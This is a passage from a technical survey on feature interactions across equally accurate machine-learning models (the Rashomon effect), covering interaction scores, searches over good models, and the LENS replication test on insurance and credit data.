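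They found the same ambiguity in survey data on 7,748 young Americans, in which the mother's and father's years of schooling predict how many years of education the child expects to complete. The correlation between the mother's and father's schooling is 0.67.

| Main effects of parents' schooling | Interaction coefficient | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | +0.017 | 0.197 |
| Quadratic curves | −0.012 | 0.208 |
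| Flexible smooth curves, fitted first | −0.002 (not significant) | 0.214 |

In a model that fits straight lines, two educated parents seem to reinforce each other. With quadratic curves, they seem to substitute for each other, and with flexible curves, the interaction disappears. The models' R² values differ by less than 0.02, but a strict tolerance for equal accuracy would still exclude the straight-line model.

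The last row does not prove that the interaction is absent. Matuschek and Kliegl fitted the curves first and then looked for an interaction in the residuals, so the curves absorbed any variance that the curves and the interaction could both explain. When they did this on simulated data with a true interaction coefficient of 1 and a correlation of about 0.45, the estimate shrank to 0.45. For normal features at that correlation, the share in the table would be 0.44, which suggests that substitution causes almost all of the shrinkage.

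An interaction can substitute for a nonlinear main effect even when the two features are uncorrelated. In another of their simulations, z was 4x² plus noise, so it was uncorrelated with x but strongly dependent on it. The response was x³ plus noise. A model with only linear and quadratic terms in x showed an interaction between x and z, with an average t-value of 4.1, because the product xz contains a cubic term in x. The interaction disappeared when the model used flexible main effects.

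### A copied feature in place of the original

The interaction can also move to another pair of features. If the worked example has a sixth feature that equals x₁ in 95% of cases, the two have a correlation of r = 0.9, and the best replacement for 2x₁x₂ is 1.8x₆x₂. The error from this replacement is 4(1 − r²) = 0.76, compared with 4 for dropping the term. The new model has no interaction between features 1 and 2, and the error from the replacement is 0.7% of the variance of f.

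Moving only half of the coefficient adds even less error. Using the terms x₁x₂ + 0.9x₆x₂ raises the mean squared error by 0.19, and the energy of (1,2) falls from 4 to 1. In general, moving an amount d of the coefficient onto the copy raises the error by d²(1 − r²). A copy with a correlation of 0.99 could replace the original in the interaction and add error equal to only about 2% of the term's variance.

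A model can assign an interaction to a feature, its copy, or both without changing the loss, so the split can depend on the learning algorithm. In Gao and Sun's simulation with copied features, described earlier, boosted trees regularly assigned part of the interaction to the copies, while neural networks usually did not.

### The class of models

A model class can also force interactions into a model. Gao and Sun give an example with two ±1 features and a true log-rate of ax₁ + bx₂, which is additive. A tree with three leaves can split on x₁ first and then on x₂ only where x₁ = +1. Its output depends on x₂ in only one branch, which creates an interaction of (b/2)x₁x₂. The tree's squared error is b²/2 higher than the additive function's, so it is nearly as accurate when b is small. Retraining on new data will not remove the interaction if the tree keeps the same shape.

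Larger ensembles do this more subtly. Gao and Sun ran the competing method DIAMOND on boosted trees trained on additive functions, which contain no interactions. In 96% of the false pairs it returned, both features had main effects. They attribute this to the trees spreading a little of each curved main effect over the pair.

A class that allows a choice can contain equally accurate models with different numbers of interactions. The clearest case is the FICO credit data, on which the summed score and the decision tree compared at the start also had similar accuracy. Gao and Sun fitted additive models to these data and added pair terms from different lists, then averaged the test loss over five splits of the data:

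| Pair terms added (average) | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5508 |
| 2 | 0.5508 |
| 10 | 0.5518 |
| 23 | 0.5541 |
| All 253 | 0.5915 |

The losses in the first two rows are equal to four decimals, and using ten terms raises the loss by only 0.001. Loss therefore gives little reason to prefer no interactions to two. The freedom to choose has limits, though, because fitting every pair (last row) made the predictions clearly worse.

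Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025) built a larger collection of such models for *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, a study of what users find interpretable. They trained 92 additive models of bicycle rentals, each with one, two or three interaction terms. The models also differed in which features they included, how finely they divided each feature and which curves had to be monotonic. All 92 had an R² of at least 0.83, but the paper reports only this minimum and not each model's score, so this is weaker evidence of equal accuracy than the credit data.

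### Random initialisation, other random choices and the data sample

Training a neural network involves random choices, even when the model class and dataset are fixed. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separately varied the initial weights, the order of the training data, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 networks per setting on three tabular and two image datasets. They then compared which features mattered most to each network in pairs that were similarly accurate and predicted the same class for an input.

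On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap between the networks' top features. Varying all three sources at once gave similar results, so initialisation seems to cause most of the disagreement. Changing the initial weights also made accuracy more variable, so fewer networks fell within a given tolerance, but those networks disagreed more. A large Rashomon set is therefore not necessarily diverse. On images, the sources differed much less in their effects.

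The networks that differed only in data order or dropout all started from the same initial weights. This favours the result, because networks with a common start may well end up closer together. The comparison would be stronger if Apicella and colleagues had repeated it from several sets of initial weights.

Initialisation alone can change a network's explanations even when its predictions hardly change. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained networks that differed only in their initial weights and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. The average distance between two networks' predicted probabilities ranged from 0.002 to 0.03 across the four datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. In most cases, the networks relied on very different features.

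The software that searches for a model matters too. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that automatically train many kinds of models, on 28 datasets. The important features differed more among H2O's near-optimal models than among AutoGluon's. Part of this difference may come from how importance was measured, because the scores for H2O's deep-learning models came from network weights, while those for most other models came from shuffling feature values.

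All three studies measured the importance of single features, not interactions. Interactions are probably less stable because they tend to be smaller than main effects, so the same tolerance can change them by a larger proportion. This is an inference from the √ε rule, and it does not show that initialisation is also the main source of variation for interactions.

None of the three experiments isolates the effect of the data sample. Gao and Sun provide evidence of its effect on interactions. They repeated their selection of pairs on five random splits of the FICO data, with about 2,800 applications for each model. The resulting lists had an average Jaccard similarity (the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs) of 0.05. On a second credit dataset, with about 8,000 card holders per model, the average was 0.21, and only one pair appeared on all five lists. These lists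 contain only pairs that had passed a test on a second model, so unfiltered rankings might differ even more.

### When the differences shrink

More data makes the coefficients more precise. In the French motor data, with about 180,000 policies per model, 11 of the 36 possible pairs were on Gao and Sun's list in at least four of five splits. These interactions are also stronger than those in the credit data, so sample size is not the only reason for the better agreement.

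Collecting more data does not shrink a Rashomon set if its tolerance ε stays fixed. An analyst who accepts any model within 1% of the best will accept the same range of coefficients after collecting a million more rows. The extra data help only if the analyst uses them to justify a smaller ε. Suppose the outcome has noise with standard deviation σ, and two models differ only by d in the coefficient of an orthonormal term. On the same n test rows, their mean squared errors differ by d², with a standard error of about 2σd/√n. The difference exceeds two standard errors when n is above 16σ²/d², which is 400 rows for σ = 1 and d = 0.2.

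Doubling the noise quadruples the number of rows needed to tell two models apart. This is one reason why noisy outcomes, which Rudin and colleagues identify as a cause of large Rashomon sets, leave so many models that the data can't rule out.

Dependence between features multiplies the number of rows needed by 1/v. For the product of two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, 1/v is 50, so the same comparison needs about 20,000 rows if the main effects can take any shape. When features are only partly dependent, enough data would eventually separate the two explanations, so Matuschek and Kliegl's conclusion that statistics alone cannot resolve the ambiguity is too strong. But it fairly describes many real datasets, where the sample is limited and nobody knows the right shape of the main effects. If the features are independent, main effects and copies can't substitute for the interaction,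 but the basic range of β ± √ε remains.

The models also differ most where the data are sparse. At ρ = 0.9, the product x₁x₂ and its additive approximation A give 4 and 3.88 at the input (2, 2), but −4 and 3.88 at (2, −2). The second input is about nine standard deviations from what the correlation predicts, so it would not appear in any realistic test set. A partial-dependence surface includes such combinations, which is why interaction energy differs so much between two models that agree on nearly all the data.

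Weighting by the joint distribution of the features gives much closer scores. Under the generalised functional ANOVA described earlier, the interaction energy of x₁x₂ is the approximation error, 0.02, and that of A is 0. With two features, the square root of this energy never differs by more than √ε from its value in the best model. However, this weighting makes x₁x₂ look almost free of interaction, which would mislead anyone who plans to use the model after the correlation changes. They need observations in which the two features depart from their usual correlation, ideally from an experiment that sets them independently.

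## Measuring the range of interaction scores across good models

For independent ±1 features, the formula β ± √ε gives the range of an interaction across equally accurate models. Most model classes have no such formula, so researchers have to search the Rashomon set and record the lowest and highest scores they find. The measured range therefore depends on both how the interaction is scored and how the set is searched.

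The idea comes from work on single features. Fisher and colleagues measure a model's reliance on a feature by scrambling the feature and dividing the new loss by the original one. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the loss doubles. Model class reliance is the interval from the smallest to the largest value in the Rashomon set. Rudin and colleagues report an example from the FICO data, where a logistic regression has an accuracy of 73.1% and a two-layer additive model has 73.8%. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raises the loss of the logistic regression by 23% and leaves that of the additive model unchanged. In 2020, Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin introduced variable importance clouds, which keep the importances of all features together for each good model. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) describes this as mapping the joint structure of importance.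 Separate intervals don't show which values can occur in the same model.

### Scores from changes in loss

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, extended this approach to interactions. Their feature interaction score (FIS) for features i and j is

FIS(i,j) = φ(i,j) − φ(i) − φ(j),

where φ is the increase in expected loss when random, independent values replace the features in brackets. The score is zero if replacing both features does exactly as much damage as the two separate replacements add up to. The "cloud" for a pair is the set of its scores over the Rashomon set, and its range runs from the minimum to the maximum.

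To generate models, they take one trained network f and multiply each input by a number. These multipliers form a mask m, and the new model is f(m₁x₁, …, mₚxₚ). The search works as follows:

1. Increase one feature's multiplier from 1 in small steps for as long as the loss stays within ε of the original network's loss. When a step goes too far, try one a tenth of the size.
2. Do the same in the other direction, and repeat for every feature.
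3. For each pair, combine multipliers whose separate loss increases add up to a chosen part of ε, and compute the FIS of the resulting models.

The paper's illustration produces 36 models for a pair of features by using nine ways of splitting the tolerance between them, each with four combinations of directions. The method is fast because it searches once per feature and reuses the results for every pair and larger group.

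However, the combined models can exceed the tolerance because the search checks only one multiplier at a time. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and plot the combined loss in a "halo plot". One of their example functions is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, two multipliers that each add 0.05 to the mean squared error can together add from 0.05 to 0.17, depending on whether each multiplier is above or below 1. With ε = 0.1, some of these combined models are outside the Rashomon set.

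### The score on a function without interactions

A loss is a nonlinear function of the output, so it can create interactions just as a change of output scale can. The simplest test is a model that exactly computes an additive function, y = x₁ + x₂. Suppose both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ.

Replacing x₁ with an independent draw x₁′ causes an error of x₁ − x₁′, whose mean square is 2, and the same holds for x₂. Replacing both features with separate independent draws causes an error with mean square (2 + 2ρ) + 2 = 4 + 2ρ. The FIS is therefore 4 + 2ρ − 2 − 2 = 2ρ under squared loss and √(4 + 2ρ) − 2√2 under root-mean-square error.

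| Loss | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| Root-mean-square error | −0.83 | −0.59 | −0.42 |
| Mean absolute error, normal features | −0.66 | −0.47 | −0.34 |

A function without interactions should score zero, but only one of the nine entries is zero. Shuffling the two features as a pair, which preserves their correlation, would change the squared-loss score from 2ρ to 4ρ.

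Li and colleagues connect the FIS to ArchDetect, the finite-difference detector described earlier, through their choice of loss. They call this loss root-mean-square error, but the formula they print is the mean absolute error. They then simplify it to y − f(x), with no absolute value, which turns the FIS into an interaction contrast of the model's output (up to sign). This simplification is valid only if every prediction stays on the same side of the outcome. In the additive example, replacing a feature pushes the prediction above the outcome as often as below it, so the equivalence fails. The FIS reached an AUC of 1.0 on the four functions from the 2020 ArchDetect tests, but only in the contexts that ArchDetect checks, so this result is not independent support for the loss-based score.

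Under squared loss with independent features, we can work out exactly what the FIS measures. Suppose a product of ±1 features has coefficient β in the function that generated the data and b in the model. It contributes (β − b)² to the loss. Once random values replace any of its features, the model's term is unrelated to the true one and the contribution becomes β² + b², an increase of 2βb. If the product contains both i and j, this increase appears once in each of the three φ terms, which leaves 2βb − 2βb − 2βb = −2βb. A product with only one of the two features cancels out. So

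FIS(i,j) = −2 Σ βb, summed over the products that contain both features.

When the model is exact, b = β, and the score is −2 times the average interaction energy across contexts. In the worked example, f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅, the pair (1,2) scores −8, (3,4) scores −20, and (3,5) and (4,5) each score −18. The FIS is smallest in magnitude for (1,2), which the mean squared Hessian also ranks last of the four. The score's sign does not show the direction of the interaction, because changing 2x₁x₂ to −2x₁x₂ in both the data and the model would leave the score at −8.

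The formula also has a serious gap for models that are not exact. It multiplies b by β, so an interaction that the model has learned by mistake scores zero. With ε = 0.05, the Rashomon set of the worked example contains models with a term of up to 0.22x₁x₃. These models differ in how they use features 1 and 3, yet the pair's FIS is zero in all of them. For (1,2), the score ranges from −8.9 to −7.1.

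The width of such a range is 4|β|√ε, so a wide range can indicate a strong interaction rather than an uncertain one. This may explain what Li and colleagues found for 360 MXenes, layered materials that could be used in batteries. When the model predicted induced charge, pairs that included ion type had wide ranges. They note that the ions cause the charge, so these interactions could well be strong.

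### Accurate models with the wrong interactions

Li and colleagues motivate the method with a network that predicts well but has learned the wrong interactions. They trained it on the 2020 ArchDetect function that combines a 3-feature condition with a 20-feature one. The network's AUC for identifying the true interactions was 0.56, barely better than guessing.

Such a result is almost inevitable with this function, because nearly all of its true pairs depend on the 20-feature condition, which is too rare in random data for a network to learn. The example proves that good predictions do not guarantee correct interactions, but it gives little evidence of how often networks get interactions wrong when those interactions affect more of the data.

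They then searched the Rashomon set around this network and found that the range of each pair's score exceeded the detection threshold. They conclude that whenever the original network lacks an interaction, some model in the set contains it. But one of the four pairs they plot does not interact in the function. If its range also exceeds the threshold, the ranges cannot separate true interactions from false ones.

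Their other motivating example is the quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0, with solutions

(−b + √(b² − 4ac))/2a and (−b − √(b² − 4ac))/2a.

The two formulas predict different targets, although Li and colleagues treat them as error-free models with different interactions. For x² − 3x + 2 = 0, one formula gives 2 and the other gives 1. If the target is the larger root, the second formula has an error of 1, so the two do not belong to one Rashomon set with a small tolerance. The additive FICO score and the decision tree are a better example because both predict the same outcome.

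Another problem with the numerical version of the example is that a, b and c are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so about three quarters of the equations have no real roots. One of the two roots also grows like b/a as a approaches zero, so its expected squared loss after replacing a is infinite. The "ground truth" score of 21.3 for (a,b) therefore depends on how small the smallest sampled values of a were.

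Later that year, the same team repeated the experiment in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2024), keeping a above 0.01 and drawing b and c between −1 and 1. The true score for (a,b) became −11.0. The score for (b,c) was −0.18 with a standard error of 0.30, which is indistinguishable from zero even though b and c interact in the formula. Both papers count it as a success that the ranges contain the true values, but this is weak evidence on its own because a wide enough range will contain any value.

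### How much do the scores vary?

The main real-data experiment uses records of 7,214 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with six features and ε = 0.05. Li and colleagues compared three ways of finding models: their greedy search over masks, adversarial weight perturbation (small changes to a trained network's weights, chosen to have a large effect), and training with different random seeds. The table gives the FIS ranges for two of the 15 feature pairs.

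| Pair | Greedy search | Weight perturbation | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and prior offences | −0.0012 to 0.0020 | −0.00017 to 0.00014 | −0.000010 to 0.000012 |
| Gender and current charge | −0.0136 to 0.0037 | −0.00035 to 0.00021 | −0.000020 to 0.000016 |

For the interaction between age and prior offences, greedy search finds a range about ten times as wide as weight perturbation does and about 145 times as wide as random seeds do. Greedy search finds the widest range for gender and current charge, but the other two methods find it for juvenile crime and current charge.

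According to the abstract, interactions "can vary dramatically in importance for similarly accurate predictive models". Whether this is fair depends on the question. The widest range is the most informative for showing what some acceptable model could do, because the range over the full Rashomon set must be at least as wide as that of any sample of valid models. The random seeds are more relevant to what another analyst would get by retraining the network, and the scores hardly change between seeds.

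The small variation across seeds is surprising, because Müller and colleagues found that networks with different initial weights often relied on very different features. The variation here may be small because the networks contain so little interaction to begin with.

The scores are also small compared with the tolerance, ε, which is 0.05. The largest absolute score in any of the 45 ranges is 0.0136. If ε is an absolute loss, as in the paper's definition, every measured interaction effect is smaller than the loss difference that the tolerance allows. All 45 ranges include zero, but this does not mean that each interaction is absent from some good model, because a loss-based score can be zero even when the interaction is present.

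A comparison for single features raises doubts about the measurements themselves. Li and colleagues set their model class reliance beside the values from Dong and Rudin's variable importance cloud, using the same logistic model and the same ε:

| Feature | Greedy search | Variable importance cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1.072 to 1.141 | 0.987 to 1.060 |
| Race | 0.919 to 1.007 | 0.994 to 1.037 |
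| Prior offences | 1.123 to 1.372 | 0.988 to 1.116 |
| Gender | 0.900 to 0.986 | 0.989 to 1.032 |
| Juvenile crime | 1.278 to 1.390 | 0.992 to 1.097 |
| Current charge | 1.004 to 1.095 | 0.990 to 1.021 |

They emphasize that their ranges are mostly wider. But for age, prior offences, gender and juvenile crime, the two methods' ranges do not overlap. Both ranges for a feature should contain the starting logistic model's reliance on it, so the two methods cannot have measured the same quantity in the same way.

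A range also depends only on its two most extreme models. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a later alternative for single features, the Rashomon importance distribution, which shows how importance is distributed over the set of good models and adds confidence intervals. An equivalent for interactions would show whether many good models score near the extremes found by the greedy search or only a few do.

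### Models that masks cannot reach

Li and colleagues argue that masks can stand in for any model in the Rashomon set. Their argument shows at most that a masked network can have about the same loss as another good model, but the two could still use different interactions.

Masks only rescale the inputs of one network, so they cannot introduce an interaction that the network lacks. If the network treats x₁ and x₂ additively, it has the form g(all features except x₁) + h(all features except x₂), and rescaling the inputs leaves a sum of the same form. A mask therefore cannot turn the additive FICO score into the decision tree.

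Masks also make it hard to remove an interaction. For 10x₁ + 10x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with independent ±1 features and ε = 4, the √ε rule gives the product's coefficient a range of 0 to 4 in the full Rashomon set. A mask changes the function to 10m₁x₁ + 10m₂x₂ + 2m₁m₂x₁x₂, so any large change to the product also changes the main effects, where errors add far more to the loss. With masks, the coefficient can therefore range only from about 1.5 to 2.6.

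The masks also make the pairs' interactions depend on each other, because reducing the multiplier for prior offences changes every interaction that involves that feature. Li and colleagues report that when a model relies less on the interaction of prior offences with juvenile crime, other pairs among prior offences, juvenile crime and current charge can compensate. Some of this pattern may come from the masks rather than the data, since the three pairs share only three multipliers.

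### Additive models and trees

Searching a simpler model class more completely avoids some of these problems. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, divide each feature into bins and give each bin a coefficient. For fixed bins, the Rashomon set is convex, and they approximate it by an ellipsoid,

(ω − ω_c)ᵀ Q (ω − ω_c) ≤ 1,

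where ω is the list of coefficients, ω_c is the centre and Q determines the shape. An optimizer can then find the lowest and highest importance of a feature over the whole ellipsoid instead of relying on a sample.

In their diabetes model, glucose had both the highest minimum and the highest maximum importance, so it matters in every good model of this class. They also examined a sudden dip in one feature's curve in a model of intensive-care deaths. Of 10,000 models drawn from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump at the same place, and some of the others had an upward one. Only about 0.01% of the data fall in the bin at that point, so the loss barely constrains its coefficient.

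These models have only single-feature terms, so every interaction range is zero. But one could add a table of pairwise effects to ω, with one coefficient per cell. For a fixed feature distribution, interaction energy is quadratic in these coefficients, so its minimum and maximum over an ellipsoid should be practical to compute for a moderate number of pairs. All the coefficients could change together, and the range would include models in which curved main effects replace an interaction. Masks cannot produce such models because they stretch existing curves without giving them new shapes.

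Decision trees already contain interactions. Rudin and colleagues describe TreeFARMS, an algorithm that finds every sparse decision tree whose loss plus complexity penalty falls below a threshold. Computing the interaction energy of each tree would give exact ranges for that class. The minimum of each range would need careful interpretation, because a small tree's shape can force it to include an interaction. An interaction found in every good tree might still be absent from an equally accurate additive model.

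Li, Barnard and Deng made a partial attempt on recidivism data, adding up the widths of the FIS ranges for each search method. TreeFARMS had the largest total for single features, and a new version of their own method had the largest for pairs. With a tolerance of 10% of the loss, TreeFARMS returned over 20,000 trees, too many for them to evaluate in full. Some trees also exceeded the tolerance when compared with a neural network that had a lower loss.

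The pairwise totals are hard to interpret because the features include separate indicators for age under 21, 23, 26 and 46. Replacing these indicators independently creates people who are under 21 but not under 23. Strongly dependent features can also have a nonzero FIS even in an additive model, so part of the total width may not come from interactions.

### Work since 2025

No later study appears to have measured the range of an interaction score over a fully enumerated set of models. Most recent work develops better ways to find the set and tests them on single features. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collects many good sparse linear models and reports the minimum and maximum importance of each feature. In one test, feature 599 appears in place of feature 600 with similar importance, which suggests the two are nearly interchangeable.

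*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) enumerates good trees and can stop at any time. It compares importance rankings from the best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On a bank dataset, Kendall's τ with the 10,000-tree ranking was −0.22 for the best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. On 17 datasets, τ was at least 0.7 with 100 trees. A few hundred trees may be enough for a stable ranking, but the minimum or maximum score could still depend on a tree further down the list.

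*CASHomon Sets* (2026) searches several model classes at once. One of its sets contains 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks, 33 decision trees and models from other classes. For an indicator of prior offences, most sparse trees from TreeFARMS had a scaled importance near 0 or near 1, while many models in the mixed set fell between 0.25 and 0.6. A range computed for trees alone would poorly reflect the way good models in general use this feature, and the same could easily be true of interactions.

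*Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026) is the closest recent work on interactions. It treats each combination of factor levels in an experiment as a cell, and groups cells whose expected outcomes are statistically indistinguishable. Each grouping is a different hypothesis about which factors interact. In a 2×2 experiment, for example, three cells with one mean and a fourth with another imply an interaction. Analysts could compare the good groupings to see which interactions they share, but this requires a manageable number of cells, and a dataset with dozens of continuous features has far too many.

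## Replication in a second model, and claims about a single model's logic

No search yet covers all the accurate neural networks or boosted trees for a dataset, so the full range of an interaction score across them is usually unknown. Gao and Sun ask the narrower question of whether the same algorithm learns the same interaction again from different data, which requires only two models. Their test, LENS, ranks feature pairs by interaction energy and then selects which to keep.

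### How LENS compares two models

1. Split the data into three parts and train a discovery model on the first.
2. For each pair, compute the discovery model's residual table, which is the partial-dependence surface with both main effects removed.
3. Train a confirmation model with the same algorithm on the second part. Compute its residual tables, taking the values of the other features from the third part.
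4. Compare the two tables for each pair, and keep the pair if the confirmation model reproduces enough of the discovery model's pattern.

The comparison goes cell by cell. If r_D is the discovery table and r_C the confirmation table, the reproduced share is

θ = mean(r_D · r_C) / mean(r_D²),

where the means use the same cell weights as the energy. Two identical tables give θ = 1. Invented residuals for new cars of three equally common brands show how it works (those for old cars, which are equally common, have the opposite signs):

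| Model | Brand 1 | Brand 2 | Brand 3 | Energy | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.18 | – |
| Confirmation, similar pattern | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Confirmation, different pattern | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.17 | 0 |

In the last row, the confirmation model has an interaction of almost the same strength, but it affects different brands, so nothing is reproduced.

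A pair's strength a is the square root of its interaction energy in the discovery model, and its reproduced strength is θa. LENS keeps the pair only if θa is significantly above all three of these thresholds, after a correction for testing many pairs:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength
- a quarter of the typical (root-mean-square) strength of all pairs
- 2% of the standard deviation of the discovery model's predictions.

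In the worked example, f = 10x₁ + 2x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 3x₃x₄x₅, the predictions have a standard deviation of 10.7, so the last threshold is 0.21. The pair (1,2) has a strength of 2 and the pair (3,4) has a strength of 1, so both would pass if the confirmation model reproduced them in full.

### Why the reproduced share is not enough

If both models contain a faint term εx₁x₃ that the data do not support, the reproduced share is 1 for any nonzero ε. Training on separate data makes the noise in the two models independent, so it cancels on average in the comparison, but a systematic error of the algorithm appears in both models and does not cancel. For example, the three-leaf tree described earlier turns an additive function into one with an interaction on every sample.

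In Gao and Sun's simulations with 50 features and three true interactions, a rule that required only a reproduced share above a quarter kept 234 pairs on average with XGBoost. The full test returned exactly the three true pairs in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network on data without any interactions, the first two thresholds without the third kept 403 of the 1,225 pairs on average, although the median false pair reproduced only 0.16% of the standard deviation of the predictions. Such weak pairs can pass because a threshold based on the typical strength of a model's interactions is also very low when all of them are artefacts.

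Comparing the patterns is just as necessary. Keeping every pair that was strong enough in both XGBoost models, without checking whether the tables matched, gave an average of 5.9 pairs when only three were true. Models fitted to noise have some interaction energy in many pairs, so two such models can easily have it in the same pairs.

Because main effects contribute to the spread of the predictions, a larger main effect raises the 2% threshold. If the first term of the worked example were 100x₁ instead of 10x₁, the threshold would rise to just over 2. Both (1,2) and (3,4) would then fail, leaving the list empty, even though their energies would not change. Gao and Sun suggest that analysts could instead choose the threshold to suit the application. In a motor tariff, a threshold of 0.01 on the log claim rate would exclude interactions that move the rate by less than about 1%.

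### Two actuarial studies and one set of French policies

The French motor data have 678,013 policies and nine rating factors, which make 36 pairs. Two earlier studies looked for interactions missing from a generalised linear model (GLM), the usual basis of a tariff. Each selected five pairs, and they shared only two.

Jürg Schelldorfer and Mario Wüthrich published the first list in 2019. In *Yes, we CANN!*, Wüthrich (2019) describes searching for such pairs by keeping the GLM's predictions fixed, adding a small neural network that uses only two features, and checking whether the loss falls. The loss can also fall without an interaction, because the small network can correct the main effect of either feature.

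The second list comes from Havrylenko and Heger (2022), *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks*. They ranked pairs in a neural network with a version of NID, the weight-based detector. For comparison, they computed the H-statistic in boosted trees, where five pairs had values clearly above zero. Gao and Sun count these five pairs as the second study's findings.

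The table adds Gao and Sun's results over five random splits of the data. The bonus-malus level reflects a driver's claims history.

| Pair | Study that lists it | NID rank | Average strength rank | Average share reproduced | Splits that kept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age × brand | 2019 | 7 | 1.0 | 90% | 5 |
| Driver age × bonus-malus | Both | 9 | 2.2 | 62% | 5 |
| Driver age × region | 2022 | 15 | 4.4 | 50% | 5 |
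| Vehicle age × fuel | Both | 2 | 11.4 | 96% | 5 |
| Vehicle power × vehicle age | 2019 | 22 | 13.0 | 98% | 5 |
| Vehicle age × bonus-malus | 2022 | 1 | 5.2 | 65% | 4 |
| Bonus-malus × brand | 2022 | 6 | 8.6 | 65% | 4 |
| Vehicle power × brand | 2019 | 26 | 14.6 | 63% | 4 |
| Bonus-malus × region | Neither | 5 | 5.4 | 20% | 1 |
| Vehicle age × region | Neither | 8 | 4.6 | 10% | 0 |

All eight pairs from the two studies are among the 11 that LENS kept in at least four splits. Each study therefore found part of a longer list, so their small overlap does not suggest that most of their pairs were false. But all three teams used the same policies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one had used a second insurer's data.

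The studies differ partly because their models differ. Vehicle age × brand is the strongest pair in Gao and Sun's trees but has an H-statistic of zero in Havrylenko and Heger's, so Havrylenko and Heger's trees had not learned it. The H-statistic can also be unstable. When Havrylenko and Heger computed it for one boosted model from 10,000 rows of simulated data, the two true interactions ranked first. With 100,000 rows and the same model, some pairs that do not interact got a value of 1.

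Even the final selection depended on which of two standard criteria was used. Havrylenko and Heger added each of the top pairs from their network to the GLM in turn. The best addition was bonus-malus × region by AIC, and vehicle age × fuel by BIC, which penalises extra coefficients more heavily. LENS kept bonus-malus × region in one of the five splits and vehicle age × fuel in all five.

A strong interaction may not replicate in a second model. Vehicle age × region is the fourth strongest pair on average, but the confirmation model never reproduced more than 21% of its pattern. In the first split, 62% of the pair's energy came from new cars, for which the discovery model had learned a separate correction in each region. The confirmation model's corrections for new cars were about as large but mostly did not match. Each part of the data has only a few hundred to a few thousand new cars per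 region, so both models probably fitted noise.

For vehicle age × brand, the reproduced share was between 78% and 106%. The raw data also support this interaction. New cars of brand B12 had 0.45 claims per policy-year, compared with 0.08 for older B12 cars and at most 0.19 for new cars of any other brand.

Pairs selected by replication were also more useful for prediction than pairs selected by strength. Gao and Sun added equal numbers of each to an additive model, and the LENS pairs gave a lower test loss in all 15 comparisons, across three sample sizes and five splits. With 20,000 policies per model, the boosted trees predicted worse than the additive model, but adding the six or seven pairs that LENS selected from those trees still improved the additive model.

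### Credit data, and what replication cannot rule out

LENS kept far fewer pairs in the two credit datasets, where the boosted trees were no more accurate than an additive model. On average, it kept two of the 253 pairs in the FICO data and about five in the other dataset. The average Jaccard similarity between lists from different splits was only 0.05 in the FICO data and 0.21 in the other dataset. In the FICO data, no pair appeared on more than two of the five lists, and there was no shared pair in at least eight of the ten comparisons between lists.

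In the second dataset, the selections agreed more on features than on pairs. The latest month's repayment status was part of 16 of the 26 selections, usually with a different partner. An analyst could reasonably report that this feature tends to interact with others, but could name a specific partner only for the one pair that appeared in every split.

A pair can also pass the test when its features do not interact in the generating function. In Gao and Sun's simulation with copied features, both XGBoost models usually learned part of the interaction on the copies, so two thirds of the pairs on the average list did not interact in the generating function. Raising the third threshold from 2% to 10% of the spread removed nearly all of these false pairs, but on the benchmark functions it also removed 84% of the true interactions that were above 2%.

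Confirming interactions with a model trained by a different algorithm might help, since the neural network in the same simulation seldom used the copies. Gao and Sun have not tested this. Requiring this confirmation would also drop true interactions that only one of the two algorithms can learn.

A pair that fails the test may still interact. LENS compares averaged surfaces, so it would miss (3,5) in the worked example. Each model is also trained on only a third of the data. On the French policies, the average list grew from 6.6 to 12 pairs as the training data for each model increased from 20,000 to about 184,000 policies. Raising the threshold so that a pair must reproduce half of its strength instead of a quarter would cut the list of 12 to about six.

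### Three claims that sound alike

The discovery model from the first split charges new cars differently by region in a way that main effects cannot explain, but the second model did not reproduce the pattern. "Vehicle age interacts with region" is still true of the discovery model, but it is unsupported as a claim about French drivers. Much of the argument about interactions comes from treating three different claims as one.

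A single nonzero interaction contrast can prove that a model's output is non-additive in a pair of features. In the worked example, evaluating f at the four combinations of x₃ and x₅ with x₄ fixed at +1 gives a contrast of 12. The two features therefore interact in f, regardless of what other models do or how much more data is collected. But the claim is ambiguous unless the analyst states the output scale, since a model can be additive in the log-rate and non-additive in the rate. A claim that one pair interacts more strongly than another also needs a definition of strength.

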